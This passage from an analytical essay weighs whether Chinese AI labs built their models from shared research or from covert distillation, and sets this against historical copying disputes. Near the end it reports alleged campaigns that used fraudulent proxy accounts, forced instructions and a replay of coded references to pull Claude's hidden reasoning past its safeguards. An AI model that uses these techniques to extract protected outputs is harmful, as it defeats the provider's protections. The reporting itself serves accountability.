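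Gordin believes that shortages of uranium and heavy industry slowed the project most. Suppose a country needs three years to design a bomb and four to produce the material for it, and does both at once. Stolen plans that cut the design work to one year would save no time, because the country would still have to wait four years for the material. According to Holloway, Khariton helped find 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town in 1945, and Kurchatov reckoned that it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. That may be as much time as some historians think all the stolen secrets saved.

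In the 1990s, former intelligence officers claimed the main credit for the Soviet bomb, and the scientists angrily published part of the secret record to show their own achievements. Khariton joined the argument himself in *The Khariton version*, written with Smirnov. Both groups were defending their reputations, so the wartime documents are a better guide than either group's recollections.

### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

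The Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful kind of nuclear weapon, in August 1953, and a more advanced type in November 1955. It is hard to tell whether it copied these weapons from the United States. Two American physicists disagreed about this even before the first test. In May 1952, Hans Bethe argued that the information Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets would have been of little use, because the American ideas Fuchs knew about had all turned out to be wrong. Edward Teller replied that Soviet scientists could have modified those ideas and might already be ahead.

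Russian archives have since supported much of Bethe's case, as the historian Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, drawing on a study by the Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov. In 1948, after Fuchs passed on a description of Teller's early design, the Soviet leadership set up two teams, Zeldovich's and Igor Tamm's, and only Zeldovich's received the intelligence. Soviet scientists kept working on the design derived from Teller's until early 1954 but never got it to work. The 1953 bomb came from an idea by Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's team.

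This is close to a comparison between people with and without access to a suspected source, and those without it did better. But the two groups were not completely separated. Peierls reports that Kurchatov asked Tamm to check Zeldovich's calculations, so Tamm's team must have known what the other team was attempting.

The weapon that the Soviet Union tested in 1955 resembled a design that Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had conceived in 1951, after Fuchs's arrest. Holloway's main evidence that Soviet scientists reached it independently is a letter that the project's leaders sent to Nikita Khrushchev and his colleagues shortly before the test. They wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had had the same idea, but thought it likely because of the size of the American explosions. If they had stolen the design, they would not have needed to guess, and they had little reason to deceive their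 own government in a secret letter.

But Goncharov also found that Fuchs had handed over an idea that later became central to the successful design, although Fuchs denied this to the FBI. At a conference in Russia in 1996, the former Soviet intelligence officer Vladimir Barkovsky described collecting the papers from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948 (De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*). Soviet scientists did not recognise the idea's importance at the time. They arrived at the working design six years later, and nobody can say whether someone remembered the old report or thought of the idea afresh, so historians cannot measure how much the report contributed.

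Other claims remain unsettled. In *The Nuclear Express*, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman argue that another spy at Los Alamos gave the secret away. Historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating (Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008)). De Geer reports that Arnold Kramish, who had supplied American officials with intelligence estimates, believed the influence ran the other way, and that a report about Soviet experiments had given Ulam the starting point for his idea. In *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, Wellerstein and Geist (2017) ask whether the Soviet bomb of 1953 was a dead end, as earlier historians thought. If it wasn't, Soviet scientists had their own path to the later design.

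Holloway thinks even the later work wasn't wholly independent, because the Americans set the pace. In 1949 a conference of Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Lavrentiy Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the project, did not act. On 31 January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that the United States would build one, and within a month Joseph Stalin had signed orders to do the same. Truman's announcement didn't reveal how to build the bomb, so the Soviet response was close to stimulus diffusion.

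### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a different key for unlocking them. Two groups invented this method within a few years of each other, one of them in secret.

At GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, James Ellis showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks devised a practical version in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another method in 1974. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a form of the idea for a course project in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published theirs in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the system known as RSA in 1977. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997.

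The details make a leak from GCHQ unlikely. Cocks's system and RSA both use a number N made by multiplying two large prime numbers, which is easy to do and very hard to reverse. To lock a message, written as a number M, Cocks raised it to the power N and kept the remainder after dividing by N:

C = Mᴺ mod N.

RSA uses

C = Mᵉ mod N,

where the receiver can choose e from a wide range of numbers. Cocks's formula is the special case in which e equals N. The order of discovery also differed. GCHQ found its version of RSA before its version of Diffie and Hellman's method, and the public researchers did the reverse. GCHQ had also missed digital signatures, an important use of the idea that lets a sender prove who wrote a message.

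None of these differences would be decisive alone, since someone who copied a formula could also generalise it. But together with Merkle's surviving course proposal, which shows the idea at an early and clumsy stage, they fit independent work much better than copying. However, the American researchers did not all work independently of one another. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had read Diffie and Hellman's paper and set out to build the kind of system it described.

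### Shared errors and planted ones

Scholars who edit ancient texts detect copying by systematically comparing mistakes. Before printing, scribes copied books by hand and made mistakes, which later scribes reproduced. If two manuscripts contain the same odd mistake, they probably got it from the same faulty copy. Nineteenth-century editors, of whom the German philologist Karl Lachmann is the best known, used these shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts descended from which.

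The German scholar Paul Maas set out rules in 1927 for using errors to tell how manuscripts are related. A "conjunctive" error links the manuscripts that contain it, because two scribes would be unlikely to make it separately. A "separative" error is one that no later scribe could have corrected by guesswork. If one manuscript has such an error and another has the right words, the second cannot descend from the first alone, which can clear a suspected copyist. Ordinary slips, such as skipping a line, are weak evidence either way because many scribes make them.

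A stained manuscript in Oxford gives unusually clear evidence of copying. The stain makes several words of the *Discourses* of the Greek philosopher Epictetus unreadable, and the other surviving manuscripts have a gap at the same place, so editors conclude that they all descend from the stained copy. Inferring descent from shared gaps works less well when a scribe has corrected one manuscript from another, because the corrections remove the evidence.

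Publishers of maps and reference books sometimes plant errors to detect copying. In the 1930s, the General Drafting Company put an invented hamlet called Agloe on its map of New York State. When Agloe later appeared on a map by a competitor, Rand McNally, General Drafting suspected copying. Rand McNally replied that its mapmakers had found an Agloe General Store there. The invented name had come into real use because the store's owners had taken it from a map based on General Drafting's. Even a planted error can spread innocently, so investigators need to check for that before treating it as proof of copying.

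### What the courts require

In American copyright law, a claimant without direct evidence of copying usually has to show that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. If the works are so strikingly similar that independent creation is hardly conceivable, a court may infer access from the similarity. In effect, access raises the prior odds of copying, and unusual similarities raise the odds further.

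Two lawsuits over songs turned partly on whether the accused musicians had access to the earlier song. In 1976 a federal judge found that George Harrison had copied the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", probably without realising it. The earlier song had been a hit, so Harrison had surely heard it. In the 1980s Ronald Selle persuaded a jury that the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" copied a song of his, but the courts overturned the verdict because he couldn't show that the Bee Gees had had access to his song. The band also had a recording of the session in which they composed their song.

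Proving copying does not always win a case. Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas company, planted false entries in its telephone directory, and four of them turned up in a directory by its competitor Feist. The US Supreme Court accepted in 1991 that Feist had copied, but ruled for Feist because a plain alphabetical list of names and numbers is not original enough for copyright.

Trade secret law allows a company to use a competitor's secret if it discovered the secret for itself. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main federal statute, explicitly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering (taking a lawfully obtained product apart to see how it works) from improper means of acquiring a secret. Under this rule, Hancock's study of the rubber sample would probably have been lawful. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court cited Merton's work on multiples to explain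 why someone else would probably soon discover a secret invention.

Companies that expect an accusation can create evidence of independence in advance. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies wanted to reproduce the basic software of IBM's personal computer without copying the code. One group of engineers studied IBM's code and wrote down what it did. A second group, who had never seen it, wrote new code from that description. This "clean room" procedure, which also produces dated records, showed that Phoenix hadn't copied IBM's code line by line, although the goal and the functions came from IBM.

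A company can infringe a patent without having heard of it, so a judgment for the patent holder does not show that anyone copied. Lemley reports that between 90% and 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors.

### How much weight each kind of evidence can bear

| Case | What settled it, if anything did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Newton and Leibniz | Leibniz's working papers | About 140 years from Keill's charge |
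| Bell and Gray | The courts settled the patents, but historians still dispute the leak | 12 years for the Supreme Court's decision |
| Goodyear and Hancock | Hancock's own account of seeing the samples | About 14 years from his patent application |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Deciphered messages and Fuchs's confession | About five months from the test |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | Archives settled much about the 1953 bomb, but the 1955 design is still in dispute | About 40 years |
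| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ's release of its secret work | 21 years from Diffie and Hellman's paper |

Access to a rival's work matters only if it came early enough to influence the discovery, and Leibniz's came too late. Honest rivals also often have such access because they move in the same circles, so it can justify an investigation but seldom proves copying.

Working papers are the best evidence of independence, particularly when they record mistakes and abandoned attempts, because inventing months of plausible confusion is much harder than altering a date. The papers can still mislead if a leader used stolen answers to guide the work, as Kurchatov did, because his colleagues' notes would show honest effort from that point on. Investigators therefore need to know why a team chose its direction as well as how it reached its result.

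A different route to the same result suggests independence, but a capable copyist may also change the design. Improving on the original is better evidence of skill than of independence. Soviet physicists copied an American bomb in 1949 and tested a hydrogen bomb of their own design four years later, so original later work does not show that a group's earlier work was independent.

Examining a finished product usually reveals little about its origins. Nobody proved Soviet espionage by examining the 1949 explosion, and Hancock's rubber could not show whether he had analysed Goodyear's. In most of these cases the proof had to come from archives or confessions, so it depended on somebody keeping the papers and eventually releasing them. The main exception is when two products share arbitrary details. Rural Telephone could find its false entries by reading Feist's directory because it had planted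 them in its own, and AI developers can take the same precaution.

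## What did the Chinese labs share in the open?

The Chinese labs publish long technical reports, release their weights and credit one another by name, so outsiders can follow a technique from one lab's model into another's. These reports are strong evidence that the labs drew on openly shared sources for model design. They include much less about training data, where a hidden source would be most useful.

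### Three techniques from DeepSeek

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A conventional model uses all its weights on every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead divides most of its weights among many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion on each token. DeepSeek was among the first Chinese companies to adopt this design, which others had invented, and it showed other Chinese companies how much they could achieve with few chips.

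DeepSeek did invent multi-head latent attention. Attention is how a model uses earlier tokens as it produces a new one. To avoid repeating work, the computer stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a value, which carries its content. In a long conversation, these lists take up a lot of memory. Multi-head latent attention instead stores one compressed list per token and computes the key and value from it.

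Another widely used technique is DeepSeek's recipe for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The recipe is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward, r. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

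If four of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. Earlier methods often trained a second large model to judge the first. GRPO doesn't need that second model, which makes training less expensive.

Matt White of the PyTorch Foundation, which supports widely used AI software, visited the main Chinese labs in April 2026. He writes in *Eight Days in China* that every lab he visited said many labs had built DeepSeek's innovations, especially GRPO, into their own work.

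### How far Kimi and GLM adopted DeepSeek's designs

Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3. In *Kimi K2* (2025), its researchers set the two models side by side:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
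| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Nothing about language requires exactly 61 layers, so the number is an arbitrary detail that the DeepSeek and Moonshot models share. Moonshot took it from a design DeepSeek had published, and credited DeepSeek.

Moonshot's experiments explain the differences. In small trials, adding experts improved the model without increasing the computation per token. Attention heads are separate copies of the attention mechanism that work in parallel. In trials, doubling them reduced the model's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, and going from 64 to 128 would have increased the computation needed to process long texts by 83%.

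Z.ai had to adapt DeepSeek's attention method to its own model. *GLM-5* (2026) compares the method with grouped-query attention, an older way of saving memory that stored 2,048 numbers per token, compared with 576 for DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's method did worse on all four tests, scoring 33.5 instead of 38.5 on a set of programming problems. Z.ai changed how it trained the attention weights, which raised the programming score to 36.7 and closed most of the gap on average. It also cut the number of attention heads by a third, because DeepSeek had chosen its number to suit a particular NVIDIA chip.

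GLM-5 also uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small component called an indexer picks out the earlier tokens that matter most, so the model doesn't have to examine all of them. DeepSeek trained its own model on 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to this method, while Z.ai needed only 20 billion for GLM-5. DeepSeek may have used more than it had to, but the difference suggests how much less training a method can require once somebody else has shown that it works.

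Labs have continued to combine each other's methods. GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 layers that use an attention method from Moonshot and 11 that use DeepSeek's methods (Raschka, *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*). It also uses DeepSeek's scheme for passing information between layers. Kimi K3 uses another component from the design of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and in its successor, K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek Sparse Attention replaced multi-head latent attention in 24 layers (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*).

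Developers outside China can use the same publications. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K2, a model with 688 billion weights, from scratch as part of a national programme. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the model uses DeepSeek's indexer, which lets it examine only 2,048 earlier tokens at a time, or 1.6% of a long text. Its developers found it competitive with the leading open-weight models. This is some evidence that the published methods work for other developers, although a Korean company can also train on a closed model's answers.

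Not every successful lab needed DeepSeek's attention method, multi-head latent attention. MiniMax developed its own, called Lightning Attention, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 Pro uses grouped-query attention. Z.ai's comparison also suggests that DeepSeek's method makes a model cheaper to run rather than more capable. If DeepSeek had kept it secret, its rivals would probably have spent more on memory but still had other ways to build strong models. That is what one would expect if existing knowledge had already put such models within reach of several labs.

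### What DeepSeek took from Moonshot

DeepSeek has also borrowed from its rivals. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's weights at each step of training. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the optimizer Muon in 2024. Moonshot adapted it for larger models and reported that models trained with it learned substantially more from the same data and computing power than models trained with AdamW, the usual choice.

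Muon had a weakness at large scale. The scores by which a model judges the relevance of earlier tokens could grow out of control, and in one trial they quickly passed 1,000. Moonshot's solution was to check the highest score, S, in each attention head after every training step, and to calculate

γ = min(1, 100/S).

If S is 400, γ is 0.25. Moonshot then multiplies the weights that produce the queries and the keys by the square root of γ, here 0.5, which reduces the score to 100. Moonshot calls this addition MuonClip, and trained K2 with it without any sudden jump in error.

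DeepSeek adopted the Muon optimizer for its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites Jordan's work and a 2025 paper, and credits Muon with faster and more stable training. White says DeepSeek adopted MuonClip, but the paper calls the optimizer simply Muon, so DeepSeek may not have used Moonshot's addition.

A later refinement, applying Muon separately to each attention head, is harder to classify. Z.ai reported using it in February 2026. SemiAnalysis lists "Per-Head Muon" among the techniques that Moonshot disclosed for Kimi K3 in July, and DeepSeek used a similar method in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The three labs may have thought of the same small improvement independently, which would make it a multiple, or the other two may have read Z.ai's report. Only dated internal records from the labs could show which happened.

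### Do the other labs wait for DeepSeek?

Some insiders say DeepSeek matters much more than this, because other labs build on its open base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained). Their claims appear in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, an early 2026 newsletter based on conversations in Beijing. One person described an attitude at their organisation that months of experiments could achieve less than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. The sources named Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 as models built on DeepSeek's, but the newsletter's author marks these claims as unverified and calls the broader theory anecdotal.

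Moonshot's and Z.ai's technical reports contradict the claim if it means that the companies started from DeepSeek's weights. Moonshot describes pretraining K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Z.ai describes training GLM-5's base model on 28.5 trillion. K2 also has different numbers of experts and attention heads from DeepSeek's model, so Moonshot could not simply have loaded DeepSeek's weights into it. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* announcement describes the model as a larger version of the company's own earlier Moonlight, whose design resembled DeepSeek-V3's.

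The supposed followers have also often done better than DeepSeek. K2 solved 65.8% of the real programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.8% for the then-current version of DeepSeek-V3. GLM-5 was the first open-weight model to score 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, and in July 2026 both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked above DeepSeek V4 Pro. A reader of the newsletter asked how labs that merely waited could do this. The higher scores show that the other labs added a good deal of their own work, but they don't alone refute the claim that these labs waited, since good post-training can make a borrowed base model perform better than the original.

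The timing supports the same conclusion. Moonshot evidently had not waited for V4, since it released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, four days before DeepSeek released V4. DeepSeek's researchers judged V4 to be about equal to K2.6 on agent tasks.

A weaker version of the claim fits the evidence well. Other labs watch DeepSeek for methods and save time and money by adopting those that work. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who travelled with White, found that the labs had "massive respect" for DeepSeek's research judgement (*Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Interconnects). Willison (2025) quotes Lambert as saying that some Chinese companies began building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many took just six months to come close to the best open models. Newcomers could hardly have moved so fast without published recipes, whatever else they used.

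### Reasoning models after o1

The reasoning model is the best candidate for a real multiple. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1. It disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning and that the model improved with more training and more time to reason. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba all showed early reasoning models that November. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 the same day. Both companies measured their models against o1, and Moonshot describes k1.5 as an "o1-level" model.

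DeepSeek published R1's weights and much of its method. It started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3, gave it problems whose answers a program could check, and used GRPO to reward correct answers. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason at length this way without first being trained on worked examples. Moonshot published a report on k1.5 but not the weights. Moonshot also rewarded correct final answers, but it used a different rule for updating the model, worked with images as well as text, and put more emphasis on very long chains of reasoning in training.

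Both teams left out two more elaborate approaches from the published literature. One uses a second model to grade every step of the reasoning, and the other searches a branching tree of possible solutions. DeepSeek said it had tried both with little success, while Moonshot presented their absence as a strength of its simpler method. This agreement is only weak evidence of contact between the teams, because the simpler method may work better.

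The shared release date is also weak evidence. Chinese New Year fell on 29 January, and companies like to announce products before the holiday. A year later, AI Proem's contacts were again expecting a DeepSeek release around the festival. The holiday may also partly explain the cluster of Chinese releases in February 2026.

Neither lab can have learned its method from the other's January report, and their update rules differed. But they shared some open sources, including the research literature and DeepSeek's 2024 paper on GRPO. Both had also seen o1, so this was a case of stimulus diffusion, in which seeing that something is possible prompts others to develop their own version. The labs could do so within months of seeing o1 only because they already had good base models, checkable problems and workable training methods. For these two labs at least, most of the necessary knowledge was available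 by late 2024.

That argument is weaker for labs that produced reasoning models later in 2025, because they could read DeepSeek's description and download R1. Their success shows that the recipe was usable, but it doesn't show that they would have found it themselves. The reports on R1 and k1.5 also don't rule out a hidden source, since a lab that had trained on a competitor's answers would have had little reason to mention it.

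### Two papers on sparse attention

DeepSeek and Moonshot came close to another simultaneous discovery a month later, in mid-February 2025, when they published papers within two days of each other on making attention more efficient. In ordinary attention, the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Both methods avoid this by dividing the earlier text into blocks, estimating which are relevant, and having the model examine only those in detail.

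DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention combined a compressed summary of the whole text, a closer look at selected blocks, and full attention to the most recent passage. Moonshot's Mixture of Block Attention, or MoBA, instead borrowed the idea of a router from mixture-of-experts models. It averaged the keys in each block and sent each query to the blocks whose averages matched it best. Both papers discuss Quest, a 2024 method that selects relevant blocks of stored keys and values when a trained model is running.

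Two days is far too short to develop such a method, and Moonshot reported that it was already using MoBA for long requests from Kimi's users, so neither lab copied the other's paper. Researchers could still have shared the general idea in an earlier conversation, but the public literature and the rising computing demands of long texts are enough to explain why both labs were working on it.

DeepSeek later moved to its current method, which selects individual tokens instead of blocks, and Moonshot openly adopted that method in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. Someone who compared only the 2026 models would see this borrowing but miss that the two labs had earlier found answers to the same problem, apparently independently.

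### People

Many of the researchers know one another. Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University who co-founded Z.ai, taught Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, and the two developed algorithms together. Yang then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Asia Times reported that several of the people who built R1 had trained at Microsoft Research Asia or written papers with its staff. It found no overlap between DeepSeek's team and Alibaba's Qwen team.

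Some researchers bring experience back from American companies. To Vima reports that the internet company Tencent hired two Tsinghua graduates who had worked at OpenAI, and that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, recruited a researcher from Google. But neither company is among the five labs, and returning staff can't account for most of the workforce. Interconnected reports that doctoral students on long internships do much of the work at the leading labs, and that most of these students come from Chinese universities and have not studied abroad.

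Researchers also move between Chinese labs, as they do in California. Lambert described the labs as more of an ecosystem than "battling tribes". A reader who said he worked at one of them replied that the tribalism was real and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor.

The labs probably know which problems their rivals are working on and which experiments have failed, because their researchers share teachers and move between labs. Such contact leaves few records, so nobody can say how much of this knowledge was public and how much was confidential.

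### Training data, published and purchased

The labs disclose much more about their designs than about their data, although data may matter more. DeepSeek's researchers say that V4.1-Flash's post-training used no new algorithms, and that all the substantive changes were in how they produced data and practice tasks. A competitor could read the whole report and still not have that data or those tasks.

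A lab that does its own pretraining can still learn from another model. Moonshot used a language model to rewrite factual texts in different styles for K2's pretraining data. In a trial, training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9% accuracy on a test of factual questions, compared with 23.8% for training ten times on the original text. Any lab that does this is training partly on a model's outputs, and that model may be a competitor's.

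AI Proem also heard about a trade in used training data. In this account, a frontier lab pays a supplier about $10 million for a set of expertly labelled examples and has exclusive use for one or two months. Chinese labs then buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. People in the industry joked that this was like having the quiz answers in advance.

If the story is true, several labs could obtain such data from the same source as soon as the exclusive period ended. Their models might then improve at the same time and pick up the same behaviors as the American models without being distilled from them. Whether the source counts as hidden would depend on the supplier's right to resell the data.

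The story comes from off-the-record conversations, and other visitors' reports make it less likely that such purchases are common. Lambert heard that the data on sale was relatively poor and that labs often found it better to make their own. White concluded that China has no real market for data. But the two travelled together, so their accounts are not entirely independent. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, also warns that the people they met were trying to make a good impression.

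### Can borrowed ideas make up for fewer chips?

Computing power is the main difficulty for an explanation based only on open sources. Epoch AI calculated in April 2026 that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and doubted that copied ideas could make up for that gap.

Its central point is that an idea helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers too, so if a published method doubles everyone's efficiency, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Copying also takes time. Even a lab that understood a new method the day it was released might need three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving.

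Epoch AI also doubts that the smaller labs simply have better ideas. Experiments also need computing power, and richer companies can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of chips.

To see how much this leaves to explain, suppose the leading labs' effective computing power, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of their methods, grows tenfold each year (an invented rate). A lab with equally good methods but a tenth of the computing power would then be 12 months behind. To be only six months behind, it would need to be about 3.2 times as efficient as the leaders. If growth were slower, the expected lag would be longer and the lab would need a larger advantage.

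The result also depends on the true size of the gap in computing power. Researchers at Alibaba and Z.ai told To Vima that they often have a fifth as many advanced chips as researchers at OpenAI and Google. With a fivefold gap, the same calculation gives a lag of a little over eight months, which is close to the upper end of what evaluators have measured and leaves much less of a difference to explain. White reports that several Chinese labs do some of their training in Singapore and elsewhere abroad, so they may have more computing power than outsiders think.

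R1 shows that a follower can sometimes overcome a tenfold disadvantage in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Reasoning was a new approach at the time, so unusually large reductions in compute may have been possible.

DeepSeek has since reported that V4.1-Flash's base model roughly matches V4 Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and programming with about a third as many weights. Improvements of that size could provide much of the missing efficiency if American labs did not make similar ones. Epoch AI thought distillation was the most promising way for the smaller labs to gain an advantage, because they can learn from stronger models that the leaders have already paid to develop.

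## What is the evidence that they drew on a hidden source?

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, could supply about as much extra efficiency as the Chinese labs seem to need. Epoch AI estimates that it can cut the computing power needed severalfold, and the invented example above required a 3.2-fold gain. The best evidence that the labs did this covertly comes from Anthropic, which can see the requests that reach its own models. The US government has made broader accusations but has published less evidence for them.

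### Anthropic's first account

Anthropic gave the first detailed account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get Claude's answers to more than 16 million requests. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

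Anthropic attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's share is less than 1% of the total.

DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests and shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it traced the accounts to specific researchers. Some of their prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces worked examples for training. Others had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still preparing a model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

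Anthropic disclosed totals, methods and an approximate example of a prompt, but not the account records, so outsiders can't check its attributions. It also competes with these labs and used the same announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Still, the details are specific and describe activity that would be unlikely to come from ordinary customers, so they are good evidence of contact. Anthropic also says the labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but its announcement includes no measure of how much those models contributed.

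### Larger campaigns later in 2026

According to Caixin Global (2026), Anthropic told the US Senate in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives fuller figures and accuses seven Chinese companies, including all five labs.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
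| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the totals aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average of about 250,000. Anthropic gives no counts for MiniMax or for SenseTime, an older AI company that allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

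Most of the labs wanted Claude's reasoning. Anthropic hides the full version from users because a student model can learn from it how to reach an answer, not just what the answer is. Alibaba allegedly added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer. Moonshot and DeepSeek used a more elaborate method. Claude's answers come with a coded reference to the hidden reasoning, which lets Anthropic's system look it up later in a conversation. The two labs saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. Another lab, which Anthropic does not identify, experimented with more than 12,000 requests using different tricks. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

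Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anyone who tested the two companies' models through their online services at the time might therefore have been testing Claude. Running downloaded weights avoids this problem.

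The counts are a poor measure of what the labs learned. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training software, and Z.ai used it to clean up data and judge other models' answers. Paying customers routinely use AI models for similar work. But the counts also leave out traffic that Anthropic doesn't detect and transcripts that labs buy from others.

Anthropic says Alibaba used reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to train three released models, Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The dates fit the later models better, because Qwen 3.5 first came out in February, the same month as Opus 4.6. Anthropic does not explain how it knows what Alibaba did with the transcripts, but it may have seen some of the work because Alibaba was using Claude to build its training system.

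### Accusations from Washington and OpenAI

In April, the White House made a general accusation in a memo by its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios. The memo, quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and tricks for exposing proprietary information. On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company by name of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable publicly available model, through a large covert campaign. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3. According to CyberScoop, he also did not explain how the government knew.

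The government said much more on 8 September, when three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names the five labs and a sixth company, StepFun, and describes how they allegedly disguised their requests, for instance by switching automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports allegations that DeepSeek queried Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. According to Caixin Global, the agencies also say that Moonshot used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train K3 and GPT-4o data to train K2.

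These allegations are detailed, but the evidence behind them is not public. The agencies may have their own intelligence, or they may be relying largely on the companies' reports. Caixin Global says that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation, so the advisory may not be fully independent confirmation of what Anthropic had already said.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. That is hard to reconcile with the labs' own pretraining on many trillions of tokens and their heavy spending on experiments. The advisory makes a narrower, more plausible claim about DeepSeek, which had become famous for a training cost of $5.6 million. The agencies say this figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Omitting the cost of data would understate the cost of building such a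 model, wherever the data came from.

OpenAI has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot. Just Security recounts that in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. In February 2026, OpenAI repeated its suspicions about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale, but gives no counts of accounts or exchanges.

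### Replies to the accusations

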